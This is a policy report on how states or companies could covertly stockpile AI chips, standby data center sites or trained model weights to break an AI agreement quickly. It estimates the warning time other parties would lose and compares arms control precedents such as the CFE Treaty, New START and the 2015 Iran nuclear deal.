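# Detecting AI chips and model weights secretly prepared for rapid use

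## What pre-staging means and what an agreement would forbid

Pre-staging means preparing AI chips, data center sites or trained AI models so that their owner can later put AI systems to work quickly. It matters mainly where states or companies have agreed to limit what they do with AI. Suppose two states promise to cap their stocks of advanced chips. One could fill a warehouse with unreported chips and wire a nearby building to receive them. The other might notice nothing until the chips were running, leaving it little time to respond.

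Activation means turning stored or idle assets into working AI systems. Warning time is the time between when others detect a violation and when it yields usable capability. It is zero if they notice only once the system is running. Breakout, a term from nuclear arms control, means departing from an agreed limit, openly or secretly, fast enough to gain an advantage before others respond. Pre-staging makes breakout easier because the slow work is finished before anyone has a reason to investigate.

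There is no confirmed public case of covert AI pre-staging, so the evidence on how to detect it is indirect. It comes from sources such as arms control history, chip sales records and studies of satellite images.

### Chips, data centers and weights

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the arithmetic in large AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding many numbers at once. A boxed chip cannot work until it is installed in a server with electricity, cooling and fast links to other chips. A data center is a building that supplies these to thousands of chips.

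An AI model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that function. During training, chips run the model over large amounts of text or other data and change the weights a little after each batch to reduce the model's errors. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of linked chips and lasts weeks or months. Inference, which means running the finished model, is much less demanding. One copy may need only a handful of chips, and separate copies don't need to communicate, so anyone with more chips can run more copies. The weights are stored as a file. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, so a model that was expensive to train can be copied for almost nothing.

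Because chips differ in speed, they are usually counted in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a data center chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. If an owner has *n* chips of a given type, each with processing rate *r*, they amount to *n* × *r* / *r*(H100) H100-equivalents, and the owner's total is the sum over all types. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Its predecessor, the A100, performs 312 trillion, so it counts as about 0.32 H100-equivalents. A warehouse with 10,000 A100s and 5,000 H100s therefore holds roughly 8,200 H100-equivalents.

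The H100-equivalent is a crude unit because it reflects only one measure of performance. Nvidia's H200 has the same processing rate as the H100, so by that measure it counts as one H100-equivalent. But it has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, which helps a good deal when it runs large models. Negotiators who adopted the unit would have to specify which measure they meant, and a party that wanted to stretch its allowance would look for chips that do well on the others.

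### Four forms of pre-staging

The most obvious form of pre-staging is a store of chips outside any working data center, in crates or already mounted in servers. The chips may be new, or they may be old ones that their owner has reported as scrapped. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for national policy on advanced AI, says there is no purely technical way to confirm that obsolete chips have gone out of service. A stockpile too small to matter when its owner hid it might matter some years later, because better algorithms get more capability from the same hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), a study of how states could check one another's compliance, assumes as a precaution that algorithmic progress may be rapid.

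A standby site is a building with power and cooling ready for AI chips but not yet in use. Developers routinely build these sites because the shell and the grid connection have to exist before the servers arrive, so an empty hall is not a sign of bad faith. A standby site does not have to be very large. Harack and colleagues assume, as a pessimistic premise rather than a finding, that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency. If that proves true, a treaty that monitored only giant sites could miss training spread across smaller ones.

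Stored weights, unlike stored chips, need no further training, so activating them requires only enough chips for inference. The holder may have trained the model before the agreement took effect, trained it secretly afterwards, or stolen a copy.

In the remaining form, a company or state declares all its chips and runs them on permitted work, such as answering customers' queries, while keeping the software, weights and plans for a forbidden use ready. Inspectors could not detect a switch to that use by counting hardware, because the same chips can serve customers one day and train a prohibited model the next.

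These forms are more useful in combination. Chips may sit idle for a long time if there is no powered site to install them in, and an empty site can't compute anything. But a party that has both stored weights and declared chips has very little left to do. The time each form saves can be calculated from engineering data.

### Why anyone would do it

One motive for pre-staging is to break a limit by surprise. If a state expects a short period of superiority to decide something important, in a war or in a race to a more capable model, it gains by doing as much as possible before rivals know that competition has resumed.

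A state might also want a reserve that survives an attack. This motive follows from what Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that one state's bid for AI dominance endangers all the others, whether or not it keeps control of the resulting system, so rivals have a reason to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. In their view, each state holds back because it expects sabotage, and the leading AI powers are already in this position.

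If they are right, a state has good reason to hide some chips and a copy of its best weights from saboteurs, much as nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines. But nuclear deterrence is steadier when each side's weapons can survive a first strike, because neither side has to rush, whereas AI deterrence works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable to sabotage. A rival that suspects a hidden reserve may decide that sabotage has become pointless, or that it has to come sooner and hit more targets. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency into data centers to keep the arrangement stable, and a secret reserve undermines that transparency even if the state holding it means only to defend itself.

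A company in the United States or China might also buy ahead of need as ordinary insurance, with no thought of breaking any agreement. Buyers of AI chips depend on a few suppliers and on governments that change the rules. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported, and China's suspension of its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

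It is less clear whether Chinese companies are stockpiling chips through legal channels. The H200 is the most advanced chip they can buy under US licenses, and AsiaOne quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying there was a "paucity of orders" for it. This suggests that companies are not rushing to stockpile it. But it is one official's remark about one chip, his government wants its controls to look effective, and the remark does not cover smuggled or Chinese chips.

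Suppose a guarded warehouse holds 50,000 AI chips in sealed crates, a short drive from a large electrical substation. It could belong to a general planning a breakout, a ministry that fears sabotage, or a cloud company that expects new export rules. All three would buy the same chips and store them the same way. Secrecy does little to distinguish them, because the ministry would need to hide its reserve from attackers, and a company that got its chips around export controls would hide them from the American authorities whatever it thought of arms control. Such a warehouse is about equally likely under each motive, so finding one barely changes the odds between them. The purpose can also change, since chips that a company bought as insurance can be used for a breakout three years later under a different government.

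A stockpile would look more suspicious if its owner had bought far more chips than its business could use, or had paired them with an unreported site and the networking equipment for one large training run. But the stockpile alone proves only possession, so a workable agreement would probably have to base its duties on possession and reporting, which inspectors can check, rather than on purpose.

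### What the rules would have to say

Three kinds of rule come up in discussions of AI agreements: a cap on the number of chips a party may hold, a duty to declare chips and sites to the other parties, and a ban on training or deploying certain models. These rules would apply to pre-staging at very different points.

| Form of pre-staging | Cap on chips | Duty to declare | Ban on certain training or deployment |
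|---|---|---|---|
| Stored chips | Breach if the hidden chips take the total over the cap | Breach as soon as the owner fails to report them | No breach until the chips run a forbidden task |
| Standby site | No breach | Breach only if the duty covers empty sites | No breach until forbidden work begins there |
| Stored weights | No breach | Breach only if the duty covers models | Breach if the training came after the ban, or if the ban extends to possession |
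| Declared chips kept ready for a forbidden use | No breach | No breach | No breach until the owner switches them over |

What an agreement forbids depends on its wording. A cap on chips owned would prohibit a warehouse full of unused chips that a cap on chips in operation would allow. An agreement that only bans activities would permit nearly all the preparation and apply only at activation, when warning time may already be short. The declared chips in the bottom row would violate none of these rules until their owner switched their use, so an agreement could address them only by limiting how quickly the owner can switch or by making the switch visible.

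No binding international agreement with rules of this kind is in force. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limit on chips. US export controls restrict who gets chips, but they are one government's trade rules, so a Chinese company that stores chips it bought lawfully violates no international agreement.

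The United States and China, whose participation in an agreement would matter most, held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, as China's Commerce Ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit later that month, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for communication about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. In both, the purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*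 (2026). The two governments set the next round for 27 November, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported.

Trump and President Xi Jinping also met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even a firm version of the promise would hardly limit pre-staging, because it concerns who makes decisions when a system is in use. A state could keep the promise while storing any number of chips and models.

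These published commitments do not cap chips or require either side to declare a warehouse or a model. Specialists do not expect that to change soon. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows for now. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that even incident warnings would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. VOA also reported that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

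### Ways to check compliance

If states did adopt such rules, they could verify compliance in three broad ways. The first is national technical means, which are satellites, signals interception and other monitoring a state does without the other side's consent. The second is inspection, in which people visit declared sites to count and examine equipment and, in some designs, visit suspected undeclared sites at short notice. The third is devices or security features in or beside the chips that record or restrict what the hardware does, so that an owner can show how it used its chips without revealing all its secrets to a rival.

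Harack and colleagues find that monitoring a country without its consent is useful for tracking its broad activity, such as investment in computing and power, but of limited use for learning what its computers are calculating. To learn that, they propose cooperation centered on chips, which are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. They judge that rules on data center computation cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers and add a jointly verified facility to process the sensitive results.

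That more hopeful rating applies to computation in data centers where the verification hardware is in place. The owner of a secret warehouse would not install it, and a chip without power has no activity to record. Harack and colleagues list the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the general difficulties of verifying AI agreements. Pre-staging is an example, because a state can show inspectors every chip on its list but has no comparable way to show them that there are no others.

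## How much time a stockpile of chips or weights saves

Inspectors can never be certain that they have seen every chip, so it matters what a party could do with any they missed, and how soon. Turning a crate of chips into a working AI system takes several steps, each lasting anywhere from minutes to years. A stockpile saves time only if its owner has already finished the steps that would have held up the rest.

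### From an order for chips to a working system

An owner who starts with nothing has to obtain chips, secure electricity, construct a building with cooling, install and connect the chips, train a model, load its weights onto the chips, and serve it (run it for the people or programs that use it).

How long it takes to obtain chips depends mostly on who is buying. An order for 100,000 H100-equivalents is small relative to world supply. Chipmakers had sold more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by January 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing. Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or 100,000 every four or five days, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A buyer that chipmakers are willing to supply therefore mostly waits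 for its place in the queue.

A large order is harder to fill for a buyer shut out by export controls. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping those controls, estimates that three million imported H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Over two to three years, that implies domestic production of at most 1 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents a year. An order for 100,000 would take up about a month or more of the country's entire output, and every Chinese AI developer wants the same chips.

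Getting electricity is the slow step. The property company JLL estimates that developers of new data centers in the United States wait four years on average for grid power, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. That is the time from the developer's first request until the utility delivers power, including the utility's studies, equipment orders and construction of lines and substations. In 2022 the wait was 12 to 18 months. Since then, projects have grown and requests have overwhelmed grid operators.

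Many developers avoid the queue by generating electricity on site, often with gas turbines. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compared on-site and grid power in 20 American projects, some of them unfinished. The average time from announcement or the start of construction to first operation was 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. The study raised these estimates to 18 and 30 months for a new 100-megawatt site, because queues are growing and its sample may favor unusually fast projects. It also starts counting later than JLL does, since a developer usually announces a data center only once it has a permit. That probably explains part of the gap between 30 months and JLL's four years.

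Their estimates, averaged over both routes, range from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany, with 24 in the United States. They have only moderate to low confidence in the figures outside the United States, and the ten countries they studied do not include China.

Construction goes on while the developer waits for power. At Abilene, Texas, OpenAI energized the first 147 megawatts of its Stargate data center after thirteen months. Epoch AI dates such milestones from satellite images, permits and company statements. By default, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, during which workers fit out the interior, install the server racks and connect the network. The very large sites that Epoch AI tracked took, or are projected to take, 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power.

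The best-known example of fast construction is Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported Musk's announcement in early September that its 100,000 chips had come online after 122 days "from start to finish". NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, also gave a figure of 122 days and said that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

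Both companies had a commercial interest in reporting a short build time, and it isn't clear what date they counted from. A 122-day build ending in early September would have started in early May, but Fortune dates the choice of the Memphis site to June. The 19 days may not cover the whole installation either, because training can begin on part of a cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 25,000 H100-equivalents on 11 August and 100,000 on 2 September. Even with a generous correction, the build took a few months, while an ordinary project takes one to three years.

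Phillips-Robins and colleagues call Colossus unrepresentative because xAI used mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits. That is a good reason to leave it out of a forecast for commercial developers but not out of an estimate of breakout, since a missing air permit would be unlikely to stop a government that had decided to break a treaty.

Loading the weights takes almost no time by comparison. A one-terabyte file crosses a modest link of 10 gigabits per second in about 13 minutes. If each group of chips that has the file then sends it to another group at the same speed, the number of copies doubles every round, reaching 8,192 after 13 rounds, or about three hours. A team that already serves similar models could probably open the system to users the same day, while an inexperienced one might need weeks to get its software working.

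### Only the longest path counts

Some of these steps can run side by side and others have to wait their turn. An owner can order chips, arrange power and put up a building at the same time, but can't install anything until all of that work is finished. Let *C*, *P* and *B* be the times needed for chips, power and building. Let *I* be the time for installation and networking, *R* for the training run, and *L* for loading and serving. The total time *T* is then

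*T* = max(*C*, *P*, *B*) + *I* + *R* + *L*

where "max" means the largest of the values in brackets. Suppose chips take 4 months, the building 12 and power 18. Installation can start after 18 months. An owner who has the chips in a warehouse from the beginning reduces *C* from 4 to 0, and installation still starts after 18 months. An owner who also has a finished but unpowered building gains nothing more. The total falls only when the power is ready.

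Commercial developers usually plan their projects so that chips don't cause delays. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips, the most expensive part of a data center, typically arrive at the end of construction. They also expect that fixed delivery contracts could leave chips in warehouses when a site's power comes late, which would create more innocent stockpiles.

If the owner can't buy chips when they are needed, for example under an embargo or an agreement that controls chip production, *C* may have no upper limit. A hidden stock then makes possible a project that its owner could not otherwise carry out. The same stock may be worth nothing if its owner can buy chips freely.

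Standby sites save time in either situation, and some governments help to prepare them. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, France has identified four sites near power stations that allow "almost immediate grid connection" and twelve others where the land permits are in place. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI's planned data center in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably draw its power from the grid because the Foxconn factory there already has a substation. A state in a hurry might not need to prepare a site if it were willing to take over a factory with a large power supply and send its workers home.

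### A stock of 100,000 chips

The following example is the author's own arithmetic with round numbers, and it describes no real stockpile. Suppose a party has hidden 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Running 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 100 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The world's 15 million H100-equivalents need a little over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, which works out at about 70 megawatts per 100,000. Huawei's chips use far more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or about 210 megawatts per 100,000. A party that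 can get only less efficient chips therefore has to prepare a site with two or three times the power.

The length of a training run follows from the number of operations it requires. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that they reach 40% of that rate. The stock then performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day,

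where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 29 days, and one of 5 × 10^26 takes about 145. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run, although developers rarely publish such figures and some newer models may have needed more. With a tenth of the chips, each run would take ten times as long, so a small stock gives others far more time to notice.

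A party with stored weights skips this step. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), takes up one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips could just hold the model. Sixteen chips, the number in two standard servers, have 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves 280 for the data the model works with as it answers requests. At 16 chips per copy, the stock of 100,000 chips could run 6,250 copies, each of which can handle many requests at once.

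### How much warning others get

Warning time runs from the day others detect the activation to the day the owner completes it. If activation takes *T* days and others need *d* days from its start to notice and confirm it, the warning time *W* is *T* − *d*, or zero if *d* is larger than *T*. Even a positive warning time may be too short, because governments also need time to agree on a response and carry it out.

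The table applies this to the stock of 100,000 chips. The fast columns combine the pace of Colossus with a run of 10^26 operations. The slow columns combine a run of 5 × 10^26 operations with either 30 months for a site on grid power or 150 days to fit out a finished building. Every total includes one day for loading and serving. The warning columns assume that the preparations went unnoticed and that *d* is 60 days, a number chosen only for illustration.

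| Prepared in advance | Fast: days left | Fast: warning | Slow: days left | Slow: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 92 days | about 1,060 | about 1,000 days |
| Chips only | 152 | 92 days | about 1,060 | about 1,000 days |
| Chips and site | 49 | None | 296 | 236 days |
| Chips, site and weights | 20 | None | 151 | 91 days |

Stockpiling chips alone saves no time in this table, because the top row assumes that the owner could buy them while the site was being built. Without that assumption, the top row would have no completion date. Having the site ready saves the most time, about 100 days in the fast case and 25 months in the slow one. Having the weights as well saves another 29 to 145 days. With everything prepared and a fast installation, others would find out 40 days after the system had started work.

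The 150 days in the slow case are probably too many for a true standby site, because its owner would have finished some of the interior work beforehand. A party with stored weights and thousands of declared chips already running only has to load the weights, which takes less than a day.

Pre-staging can reduce warning even when it saves no time. A sudden order for 100,000 chips might alert a rival. If the owner bought the chips two years earlier, when nobody was looking for a violation, there is no such order to notice when activation starts. If the rival would have noticed the order on day 30 but instead notices the site on day 60, it loses 30 days of warning, even though the project takes just as long.

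Finding the stockpile early gives inspectors more time. If they discover the warehouse a year before its owner begins activation, they gain that year plus the activation time listed in the table. A well-prepared violator may need only three weeks to activate the stockpile, so even detecting activation on its first day would give inspectors about three weeks.

### When detection comes after training

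In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the security website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) considers what a verification system would have to detect in time. He imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of computation and let a joint body monitor it. The agreement would aim to spare each side a surprise while both kept developing AI. Daley thinks this is plausible only if neither side expects a short lead to become a lasting one.

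Daley argues that a regime that discovers a forbidden run only after the model is trained and copied "provides information, not a warning", because by then the violator has what it wanted. He therefore asks for chips that produce evidence of their use during a run, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties the parties agree on in advance, such as stricter inspections or the loss of market access.

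The length of training runs supports his argument. Suppose that chips send in their records every 30 days and that analysts need another 30 to interpret them. A 145-day run that begins with the reporting period still has 85 days to go when the analysts finish, but a 29-day run is over before the records arrive. Larger clusters shorten runs further. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the Horinger site has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2. That implies roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, which could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about 12 days at the same 40% utilization, too quickly for monthly reports to reveal it in time.

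Daley's distinction is too sharp for some violations, however, because a copied model still needs chips to run on. If the danger comes from running thousands of copies to do weapons research, a rival that learns of the model after training still has some time to act against the chips. If a single copy is dangerous enough, for example because it can break into computer networks, Daley is right that the decisive moment has passed.

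His remedy also covers only part of the problem, because evidence from the chips during training can't reveal a model trained before the agreement began (the bottom row of the table). Daley acknowledges a related gap, which is that reasoning models can gain new abilities from more computing power at inference, without another training run. He therefore considers training computation useful to monitor for now, but expects that what is monitored will have to change.

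### How a stock ages

A hidden stock of chips loses value as the rest of the world buys more. In September 2024, Colossus was the largest AI data center in the world, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Since then the size of the largest data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and Meta's Prometheus site had reached about 760,000 by late May 2026. A stock of 100,000 is less than a tenth the size of Colossus 2, the largest site in November 2026. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, so a stock would also have aged quickly before the past two years.

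Growth in the world's total capacity leads to a similar result. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power chip makers add each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Its researchers see signs of a further slowdown but can't yet tell them from chance. They estimate that total capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year. If that rate continues, a stockpile's share of world capacity after *t* years will be its original share divided by 2.6^*t*, which is 38% of the original share after one year and 15% after two.

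H100-equivalents may understate this loss because they measure only arithmetic speed, and new chips have also improved in memory and communication. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold over the same year. On this measure, a stockpile stored for a year would keep only about 22% of its original share of world capacity.

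Idle chips also earn nothing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A company would need a strong reason to leave such chips in crates for a year, but a government that wanted a military reserve might accept the lost revenue.

Weights become outdated faster than chips by this measure. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a model that matched the largest training run when it was stored would have used a fifth as much computation as the largest run a year later, and a twenty-fifth as much as the largest run after two years. The cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has also fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level, so an old secret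 model may soon be no better than one that anybody can rent cheaply.

But these comparisons are all with rivals, and better algorithms can make the same chips more dangerous in absolute terms. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a violation every year. A result that takes 5 × 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^26 in two years, and the same 100,000 chips would need 36 days instead of 145. The warning time would shrink by more than three months.

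An agreement that froze chip production and the training of larger models would stop most of the stockpile's relative decline. The hidden chips would keep their share of world capacity, and that share would rise if other parties dismantled some of their own chips. A model that its owner withheld when the agreement began would remain among the best for as long as others obeyed the ban. If the freeze covered chips but not research on algorithms, the hidden chips would keep their rank and become more capable every year. Operators now replace chips every three to six years, but better chips keep arriving, so those intervals are a poor guide to how long an owner would keep unused chips under a freeze.

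The incentive to hide chips is therefore strongest in the last months before a freeze takes effect, because the newest chips are still on sale and their owner no longer expects them to become obsolete. If negotiations lasted a year or two, every party would have time to see this, so a count of existing chips would be most useful if it began before the limits took effect.

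## How earlier treaties dealt with stored, hidden and standby weapons

A country could move AI chips out of a treaty's reach before signing it, as the Soviet Union did with conventional weapons at the end of the Cold War. Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) on 19 November 1990. It set equal ceilings for the two alliances on tanks, artillery, armored combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. During the negotiations, the Soviet army moved more than 57,000 weapons east of the Urals, where the ceilings would not apply.

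### Tanks moved before the count

Countries could reduce the number of weapons they had to eliminate under the treaty by moving some out of the area before signature, because those weapons were then left out of the calculation. The treaty text, available from the Federation of American Scientists, required each country to eliminate at least the difference between the number of weapons it declared and the maximum it could keep. The calculation used the larger of two declarations, one made at signature and one made when the treaty took effect.

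Under the treaty, no single country could keep more than 13,300 tanks. *Over my dead body!*, a chapter in the Federation of American Scientists' history of the treaty, reports that the Soviet Union had 41,580 tanks west of the Urals in July 1988 and declared 20,694 in November 1990. If the 1988 figure had been the baseline, the Soviet Union would have had to eliminate at least 28,280 tanks. *Reduction Years*, a later chapter, puts its actual obligation at 7,575, before some additions that the Soviet government accepted in 1991.

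Avoiding destruction of the weapons was only one reason for the move. A congressional document, the Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty*, also lists unilateral Soviet cuts and withdrawals agreed with Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany. The trains would have looked the same whatever the reason, much as a warehouse of chips looks the same whether its owner fears sabotage or plans a breakout.

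The other governments learned of the move mainly because Soviet officials told them. A Soviet general described many of the transfers at a Pentagon press conference in early October 1990, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze sent the US Secretary of State a detailed letter on 13 October. The full scale became clear only on 18 November, the day before the signing, when delegates in Vienna exchanged data on their forces. According to another part of the Federation of American Scientists' history, the exchange also showed that the Soviet Union had fewer than 1,000 sites open to routine inspection. A Soviet ambassador had told his colleagues a few weeks earlier to expect 1,600. Bases that the army had emptied of tanks were no longer on the list of sites to inspect.

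US officials at first believed that the Soviet figures were short by 20,000 to 40,000 weapons. In January 1991, American intelligence reduced this estimate to between 2,000 and 3,000, about 2% of what the Soviet Union had held in 1988. The first estimate was roughly ten times too high, even though a tank is far larger than a crate of chips and American satellites had watched Soviet bases for decades.

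The dispute delayed ratification until June 1991, when the Soviet government promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons east of the Urals, including 6,000 tanks. NATO had no right to inspect there, so the Soviets agreed to leave the destroyed or converted weapons where satellites could see them. The deadline was 1995, but Russia did not finish until June 2003, according to *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* by the Arms Control Association, an American group that follows weapons treaties. The association notes that the original move broke no international commitment.

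Negotiators on AI could avoid this problem by basing each party's obligations on the chips it held on a date before talks began. They could reconstruct that number from production and sales records, as the next section explains. They would also have to decide how to treat countries outside the agreement, since a party could move chips to a data center in one of them, as the Soviet Union moved weapons to Siberia in 1990.

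### Storage inside a fence

The CFE treaty also let each alliance keep some weapons in declared storage. Of the 20,000 tanks allowed to an alliance, at most 16,500 could belong to active units, and the other 3,500 had to stay in "designated permanent storage sites". Similar rules covered artillery and armored vehicles.

NATO proposed the arrangement partly to protect American pre-staging. The United States kept complete sets of unit equipment in Germany so that, in a crisis, it needed to fly in only the soldiers. NATO also wanted to make a surprise attack harder by reducing the number of weapons in the hands of troops.

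The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX*, an article-by-article commentary on the treaty, describes the rules for these sites. Each site had to have a continuous fence at least 1.5 meters high, with no more than three gates for equipment. It could contain warehouses and workshops but no firing range, and only guards, operators and maintenance staff could be there. The owner had to report the site's location and contents to every other party. Except for a few items removed for repair, the owner had to give 42 days' notice before taking anything out, stating the dates, destination and purpose, and normally had to return it within another 42 days. An alliance could have no more than 550 tanks, 1,000 armored vehicles and 300 artillery pieces out of storage at once.

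These rules worked by making a mass removal of tanks from storage unmistakable. Other governments knew which gates to watch, and because the whole alliance could have only 550 tanks out at once, no innocent reason could explain 2,000 leaving. The rules could not physically stop an army from driving every tank out in one night, and a state was free to put a storage site right beside an active unit.

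Weapons stored outside declared sites counted as active. This removed most of the benefit of informal storage, because a country that wanted the higher total limit had to accept the fencing and notification requirements. An AI agreement could likewise count every chip as in use unless it was in a declared storage site. Inspectors would also need a way to tell that the stored chips stay off, which is a separate technical problem.

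The negotiators also foresaw that a party might label usable weapons as scrap. A country could have no more than 250 decommissioned weapons awaiting disposal at one time, or 1% of its holdings if that was more, and could keep them at no more than eight declared sites. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that it is difficult to confirm that old chips have gone out of service, and a similar limit on retired chips would address this.

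### Launchers in reserve

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, came into force in 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not. The two governments added the limit of 800 during the negotiations, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Without it, either side could have kept hundreds of empty silos and spare submarine tubes and filled them after leaving the treaty.

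New START did not limit the number of spare missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each spare carried a unique identifier and had to stay at a specified facility away from the launch sites. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory at Votkinsk. Each side could make eight inspections a year at places that held only non-deployed systems. The treaty also banned equipment for reloading launchers rapidly.

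Negotiators could worry less about spare missiles because a missile can't be fired without a launcher. The formula for activation time follows the same reasoning, since only the longest of the parallel steps matters. Limiting the scarce item makes a stockpile of the plentiful one less useful. For AI, the equivalent might be a limit on buildings with enough power and cooling for a large cluster, whether or not they contain chips. This limit would be harder to enforce because such a building, unlike a missile silo, has many uses.

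New START did not limit stored warheads either, so both sides could still increase their deployed forces quickly. *The Aftermath* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) estimates that the United States could load stored weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. Adding warheads to submarines would take many months because each boat has to return to port, and putting missiles into 50 empty silos would probably take several years. If both countries used every option, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The treaty therefore did much more to limit the filling of empty silos, the slowest option, than the loading of bombers, the fastest.

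Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped exchanging data. American officials continued to judge Russian compliance using satellites and other national monitoring systems. They found no large-scale activity above the limits, though they thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Monitoring worked fairly well without inspections, but it followed twelve years of declarations and visits, and missile bases rarely move. A government looking for hidden chips would start without such a record or fixed sites to watch.

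### Iran's stored centrifuges

The nearest precedent for stored chips is the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers, which limited Iran's centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas to raise the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Like AI chips, they fit on a truck, have civilian uses and emit no radiation of their own.

Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges before the 2015 nuclear deal. It agreed to keep about 6,100 installed for ten years and put most of the others in storage at its Natanz plant, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored them. Iran could take machines out only to replace ones that had failed. These limits, together with a cap on enriched uranium, were meant to extend the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

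The IAEA also monitored the production of rotors and bellows, the centrifuge parts that are hardest to make. It needed both kinds of monitoring to have continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that stored items have not moved and that no new ones have appeared elsewhere. The calculation is a material balance:

missing = last count + produced − destroyed − found now

Suppose inspectors counted 10,000 centrifuges, lost access for three years, and found 12,000 when they returned. Assume none had broken. If the factories made 2,000 in the meantime, nothing is missing. If they made 5,000, then 3,000 are somewhere else. The inspectors can't tell which happened without a production record they trust, and the records come from the state that denied them access.

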